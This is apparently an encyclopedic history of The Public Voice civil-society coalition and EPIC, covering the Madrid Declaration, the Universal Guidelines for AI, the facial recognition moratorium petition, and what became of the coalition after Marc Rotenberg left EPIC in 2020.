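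- Governments should suspend new systems of mass surveillance, including facial recognition and body scanners, until independent authorities have evaluated them and the public has debated them.
- There should be a new international framework for privacy, which civil society helps to write.

Most of the Declaration's demands would probably have pleased privacy regulators, since independent authorities and better enforcement were in their own interest. The call for a moratorium went further, and an attendee writing for DETECTER, a European research project, in *Conference News* (2009), thought it was perhaps the most controversial part. Even so, Stoddart, Jacob Kohnstamm of the European Union's group of regulators and Rafael García Gozalo of the Spanish authority openly supported the Declaration during the final panel, according to EDRi's *Declaration on Global Privacy Standards*. EDRi was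 a member of the coalition, and its short account does not make clear whether the three endorsed every demand.

The NGOs' Declaration is separate from the Madrid Resolution, in which the commissioners proposed their own international privacy standards the same week. The Public Voice's *39th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2017) lists the two texts separately. Individual regulators supported the Declaration, but the commissioners' conference never adopted it.

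By The Public Voice's count, 111 organisations and 106 experts signed the Madrid Declaration. The coalition kept using the text for years. It held a panel in Jerusalem called "The Madrid Declaration: One Year Later", and the Declaration was on the agenda again in Mexico City, Punta del Este and Warsaw. Effects on governments are much harder to find. The Public Voice mentioned the Declaration in its news item about the European Commission's proposal for new data protection rules, but offered no evidence that it had influenced the proposal. Ten years after Madrid, Rotenberg was still telling the commissioners that more countries needed to ratify the Council of Europe's convention.

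### The Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018

The coalition asked for comments as well as signatures on its next major text, the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The draft, dated 9 October, included an address for comments and a blank space for signatories. The coalition released the final version at its Brussels conference on 23 October, only two weeks later. The drafters had added a duty to assess a system before deploying it. They had also dropped a requirement that decisions be replicable and a rule against using data collected for AI beyond its original purpose. It is not known who asked for these changes.

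The final text has twelve principles. Two are rights of individuals: to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including "the factors, the logic, and techniques" behind it, and to have a person make the final determination. Eight are obligations on the institutions that run AI systems:

- to make clear who is responsible for a system;
- to prevent unfair bias and unlawful discrimination;
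- to evaluate a system before deployment and answer for its decisions;
- to ensure that decisions are accurate, reliable and valid;
- to establish where data comes from and whether it is good enough;
- to assess and control the physical dangers of systems that operate devices;
- to secure systems against attack;
- to terminate a system that people can no longer control.

The last two principles prohibit institutions from keeping secret profiling systems and national governments from giving their citizens or residents a general-purpose score.

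In an explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice qualified the seemingly absolute right to a human determination. It accepted that nobody can approve each decision of a self-driving car in advance, and in such cases it wanted a person to assess the outcome after a failure. It limited the ban on scoring to governments because competition and regulation might restrain a private score, while nothing would counterbalance an official one. The narrower wording was an improvement on the draft, which had banned any national score. Read literally, that would have covered a tax office's estimate of who is likely to cheat.

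The drafters called the termination obligation "the ultimate statement of accountability". They reasoned that AI systems must remain under human control, so an institution that cannot keep a system under control should not run it. They did not define control or say who decides when it has been lost. They also changed when the duty applies. The draft required an institution to act in advance, if it "will lose control" of a system, but the final version requires it to act once control "is no longer possible". This hardly matters for a program that sorts job applications, because the operator can switch it off. The draft was better for a system that people could not control, because it might be too late to terminate such a system once control was lost.

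More than 150 experts and 40 NGOs had endorsed the guidelines by the day of their release, according to EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018). The endorsers included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and former chess champion Garry Kasparov. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor and host of that year's commissioners' conference, endorsed the guidelines at the event. By November, EPIC counted more than 200 experts and 50 NGOs, from 40 countries.

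EPIC also called the guidelines "the first human rights framework for AI". This is doubtful, because the memorandum's references include an earlier, though narrower, human rights statement on machine learning, the Toronto Declaration from the same year. As in Madrid, the commissioners adopted their own text, a declaration on AI. They worked from that declaration when they discussed in Tirana how to put principles into practice.

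The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Rotenberg had two opportunities to influence them. He sat on the expert group that helped to prepare them, and at a meeting of senior officials in Paris in November 2018 he urged OECD member countries to endorse the Universal Guidelines. Both texts cover fairness, transparency, security and accountability, and both would give people information about the factors and logic behind a decision. But these ideas were common by 2018. The coalition traced its transparency principle to existing American and European privacy laws, and its references include earlier AI guidelines from the Japanese government and engineers. The 2019 Principles omit the most distinctive parts of the Universal Guidelines, the ban on general-purpose scoring and the duty to terminate, which would have been better evidence of influence. Rotenberg may well have strengthened the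 language on rights as a member of the expert group, but no known drafting record shows it.

### The call for a moratorium on facial recognition, 2019

The Public Voice apparently held no conference in Tirana. The official report describes side events by Facebook, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and many others, but none by EPIC or The Public Voice. The Public Voice's own list of events ends with Brussels. The ICDPPC's *Conference Programme* (2019) lists Rotenberg, as "CEO, EPIC Public Voice", for a commentary on the first public panel, on 23 October. He used it to present the coalition's declaration, according to EPIC's *Civil Society Urges Global Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2019). The official summary of his remarks includes the call for a moratorium but does not mention the declaration.

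The Public Voice's *Declaration* (2019) takes up one item from the Madrid moratorium. The signatories argued that facial recognition differs from other biometric technology because it can identify people across a whole city at once, usually without their noticing. They made four demands of governments:

- suspend further deployment of facial recognition for mass surveillance;
- review existing systems, and destroy any data obtained unlawfully;
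- study bias, privacy, security and the wider social effects;
- set legal, technical and ethical rules before deploying any more.

The opening sentence calls for a moratorium on the "use" of the technology for mass surveillance, but the first demand covers only further deployment. A city that already had such cameras could therefore have kept using them during the review.

More than 60 organisations had signed by 23 October, as had experts in 30 countries. The organisations included Privacy International, Access Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, according to Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that also signed. By March 2023, more than 110 NGOs had signed, according to EPIC's *Reason Magazine* (2023).

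The declaration had little chance of changing what the commissioners did that year, because they had already adopted their resolutions at their closed session on 21 and 22 October, before Rotenberg spoke. None of the six resolutions was about facial recognition. The restrictions the signatories cited, such as a Swedish ban in schools and a Californian ban on police body cameras that recognise faces, came before the declaration, so they were not results of it.

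The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the petition and urged others to do so, but he wrote in *Public Voice Launches Petition for an International Moratorium on Using Facial Recognition* (2019) that he did not expect countries to adopt the moratorium. He wanted people to register their dissent. One of his readers, Rolf Weber, saw a parallel with encryption, where opponents of regulation had always argued that nobody could withdraw the technology once it was available. This is a fair challenge to a coalition that began by opposing controls on encryption. But the signatories were asking governments to stop installing their own surveillance systems, which is much easier than recalling software that anyone can copy.

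## What happened after Marc Rotenberg left EPIC in 2020

EPIC's board announced on 21 April 2020 that Rotenberg was leaving. Five days earlier Protocol, a technology news site, had reported that he worked in EPIC's office for two days in March without telling his staff that he was awaiting the result of a COVID-19 test. The test was positive. Rotenberg acknowledged in a memo to staff and the board that he should have quarantined and told them, according to the Benton Institute's *EPIC is in turmoil after its president took a coronavirus test*, which summarises Protocol's report. He disputed that account of the memo in April 2021, when he sued Protocol and its sister publication Politico for libel and invasion of privacy. In his complaint, quoted at length in *The Libel Portion of the Rotenberg v. Politico Lawsuit* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he maintained that he had followed medical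 advice and that the article had caused his departure. A federal judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because Rotenberg and some of the publications' owners were citizens of the District of Columbia. She did not rule on whether the article was accurate, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Rotenberg v. Politico LLC Dismissed on Jurisdictional Grounds*.

The board did not mention the test in its announcement. In EPIC's statement (2020), board chair Anita Allen praised Rotenberg's work and said that "the time has come for new leadership". Alan Butler, the general counsel, who had joined EPIC in 2011 and managed its court cases, became interim director. The board appointed him permanently after a six-month international search. In an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he said his top priorities were a comprehensive American privacy law and an agency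 to enforce it. He did not mention the coalition or the OECD, though he may not have been asked about them.

He also took over when EPIC, which had about a dozen staff, was facing funding difficulties, according to Protocol. Rotenberg's complaint partly supports this. He had assured the staff that there was funding for at least six months, but the markets had fallen and EPIC would probably have to cancel its annual fundraising dinner. An organisation short of money has good reason to cut travel and conferences abroad before lawyers.

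### The Public Voice at EPIC since 2020

The Public Voice still has a website, but little on it is recent. Its list of events ends with one in Brussels in October 2018. In November 2025 the home page featured the Universal Guidelines for AI, the declaration on facial recognition and International Privacy Day (28 January). It still carried an announcement that civil society "has launched" the declaration, six years after the launch.

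The latest known conference is therefore the one in Brussels, and the latest known statement is the facial recognition declaration of October 2019. More organisations signed the declaration later, but all of them could have signed within the first few months, while Rotenberg was still at EPIC. Grants are harder to trace than conferences, and the EPIC Public Voice Fund could have kept paying them even if no more events were held.

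EPIC has also changed how it describes itself. One of its stated aims used to be "to promote the Public Voice" in decisions about the Internet's future. This aim was still in EPIC's *Press Kit* after Rotenberg left, since the kit names Butler as executive director, though someone may have updated only the names. By June 2026 the mission in EPIC's *About Us* was to secure the right to privacy "through advocacy, research, and litigation". EPIC listed seven projects: surveillance, consumer privacy, AI and human rights, online platforms, telephone subscribers, health privacy and open government. Several are built around American statutes or agencies, and none is about bringing NGOs to international meetings.

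EPIC still says that it "organizes conferences for NGOs", but this is weak evidence that the old work continues. The whole sentence, which also mentions court briefs, open government cases and speaking to Congress, appears in the old press kit, and EPIC seems to have carried it over without much thought.

EPIC still works internationally, however. Its *Annual Report* for 2024 lists international privacy among its programme areas. That year EPIC urged the European Commission to address gaps in Europeans' protection against surveillance when companies send their data to the United States. It also sent comments to the Dutch data protection authority about systems that claim to recognise emotions, and to the British privacy regulator. In May, at the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference in Brussels, it presented an award to a campaign whose Portuguese name means "take my face out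 of your sights". EPIC also gave a posthumous lifetime achievement award to Ross Anderson, the cryptographer who had spoken at the Paris conference in 1996.

EPIC still deals with foreign regulators, but mostly by writing to them in its own name. In Brussels it was a guest at a conference run by others. Under The Public Voice, it had brought other groups together and helped them agree on what to say.

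The Universal Guidelines have lasted better than the coalition. EPIC's *AI Policy* reproduces all twelve principles and credits The Public Voice with organising them. It lists them with several other frameworks, including the OECD's AI Principles, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. EPIC writes that more than 250 experts and 60 organisations endorsed the guidelines in October 2018, but its counts were still lower that November, so the figure must include people who signed later.

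### The guidelines and the name at CAIDP

Rotenberg founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) in 2020. The centre was at the Michael Dukakis Institute when he sued Protocol the following April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *When Is It Tortious to Report on Someone's Positive COVID Result?*. It later became an independent non-profit in Washington. Its main product is an annual comparison of countries' AI policies, and by 2025 it had a research network in more than 120 countries. Rotenberg was still running it in 2026.

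Some of his work at EPIC continued at CAIDP. In September 2019 EPIC published his *AI Policy Sourcebook*, a collection of AI frameworks that included the Universal Guidelines. CSISAC called it the first compendium on AI policy. By 2025 the *Sourcebook* was a CAIDP publication.

CAIDP also took up the guidelines, holding a conference in Washington on 5 October 2023 to mark their fifth anniversary, review how far governments had put them into practice and invite new endorsements. CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* states that many of the principles "have been adopted in national law and international AI policy frameworks". CAIDP's summary of the conference gives no examples, and a law that resembles one of the principles need not have been based on it. CAIDP also named sustainability and gender equity as subjects that had emerged since the guidelines were issued.

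By 17 November 2023 the new endorsers came from 41 countries. CAIDP's list has more than 110 names, including students, consultants, lawyers and academics. About one in seven gave CAIDP as their affiliation or described themselves as one of its researchers or fellows. Their support may be sincere, but it makes the list a weaker sign of outside backing than the 2018 one, which included large independent bodies such as the European consumer organisation BEUC.

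Accounts of who produced the guidelines have also diverged. EPIC credits The Public Voice. CAIDP's conference summary credits "computer scientists, human rights experts, NGO advocates, and scientific societies" and names neither the coalition nor EPIC. According to Rotenberg's American Law Institute biography, he drafted them. These accounts can all be true if Rotenberg wrote the text, the coalition circulated it and the others signed it. CAIDP also writes that the guidelines came out "at the Global Privacy Assembly Conference (formerly ICDPPC)". The commissioners' conference did not have that name in 2018, and the coalition had released the text at its own event alongside the conference.

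The phrase "public voice" has also moved to CAIDP, where *Public Voice* is a web page that helps people take part in government consultations on AI. It has covered China's draft rules for generative AI, a national AI policy in Nigeria, a commission of jurists in Brazil, a bill on algorithmic discrimination in the District of Columbia and, in July 2024, the European AI Office's consultation on general-purpose models. A typical entry explains what the officials are asking and gives the deadline and the address for replies. CAIDP sometimes also suggests what to write. In 2023, when a US agency asked how to hold AI systems accountable, CAIDP recommended that people stress the need for impact assessments, which examine a system's likely effects.

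This work is useful, and in one respect more open than the coalition's, because anyone with an Internet connection can answer a consultation without travelling. But each person replies alone to a question that officials have already framed, and may never find out whether anyone read the reply. CAIDP recognizes this problem and argues that agencies need not agree with the comments they receive but owe the public a "reasoned response". At a Public Voice conference, the groups chose their own subjects, negotiated a common text and could present it to a minister or a commissioner in person. Separate replies to a consultation are unlikely to have produced the Seoul Declaration.

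Rotenberg kept the kind of access he had in 1996, when he was the privacy expert on the OECD's cryptography panel. He served on the expert committees that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the American Law Institute calls the first international treaty on governing the technology. His role did not necessarily give the groups he used to bring with him a place in the drafting.

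### Civil society at the OECD and the Global Privacy Assembly

Civil society still works with the OECD through CSISAC, the advisory council that the coalition's campaign helped create in 2008. Rotenberg was on its steering committee until at least 2019. That year he was due to attend a round of OECD meetings with Valeria Milanes of the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles in Argentina and Carolina Botero of Fundación Karisma in Colombia. CSISAC thanked EPIC and EDRi in *OECD Events* for supporting the effort. EPIC's help therefore still mattered shortly before he left, but two of the three delegates came from Latin American groups.

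CSISAC continued after Rotenberg left EPIC. In December 2020 it described itself as the voice of civil society at the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, the later name of the committee that had admitted it. This is another reason to doubt the suggestion in its charter that the Cancún ministerial extended its mandate to the whole OECD. CSISAC addressed a ministerial in 2022, and its latest known steering committee was for 2022–2023. Its website was still online in August 2026 with a copyright notice for that year, but many websites update such notices automatically. It is not clear who now sits on the steering committee, or whether EPIC has had a member on it since 2020.

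The situation at the commissioners' conference is even less clear. The conference became the Global Privacy Assembly at about the time of its Tirana meeting. The commissioners agreed there on a reference panel, which could in principle give NGOs their first assured way of reaching them between annual meetings. But the panel would be a poor substitute for a civil society conference if its members advise as individuals or sit beside companies. The Public Voice lists no event at any meeting held under the new name, and nobody appears to have succeeded it as the recognised convener of NGOs at the meetings of 2024 to 2026.

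### Why the conferences stopped

Rotenberg's departure doesn't explain the lapse in conferences very well, because the last one listed took place eighteen months before he left. The coalition apparently held no conference in Tirana in October 2019, though he still ran EPIC and travelled there himself. The series had also lapsed under him before. Between Warsaw in September 2013 and Hong Kong in September 2017, the coalition lists only the civil society forum at the OECD's Cancún ministerial in 2016.

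CSISAC's rise explains part of the decline. Once civil society had a formal place at the OECD, The Public Voice no longer needed to hold its own conference alongside each ministerial meeting. The Cancún forum took place in CSISAC's name, although EPIC described itself as one of the hosts. But CSISAC's success at the OECD can't explain why the coalition stopped holding conferences at the commissioners' meetings, where most of its conferences after 2008 took place and where CSISAC had no comparable role.

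The pandemic made in-person meetings impossible in 2020, just as EPIC changed its director and worried about money, but it poorly explains the years since. By 2024 EPIC was presenting awards in Brussels and could have met other NGOs alongside a commissioners' meeting. The new name and the reference panel explain even less. At most, the panel might have made a separate conference seem less necessary, but the coalition had already missed Tirana by then.

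The earlier gap is also some evidence that Rotenberg mattered. After four years without a conference at the commissioners' meetings, the coalition held one in 2017 and another in 2018, both while he led EPIC. About eight years have passed since then without another, and for most of that time EPIC has had a director with other priorities. EPIC's new mission statement is also consistent with this. The most likely explanation is that the conferences were already irregular, the pandemic ruled one out in 2020, and afterwards nobody at EPIC was motivated enough to revive them.

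But Rotenberg does not appear to have revived the coalition's events either. He had the contacts, his own organisation, CAIDP, and a text with hundreds of endorsers. He marked that text's anniversary with a conference in Washington, about ten days before the commissioners met elsewhere. If the coalition had depended only on his enthusiasm, a similar series should have appeared at CAIDP. He may have lacked the money, or felt that the format belonged to EPIC. He may also have needed it less, since by then he could take part in drafting a treaty himself.
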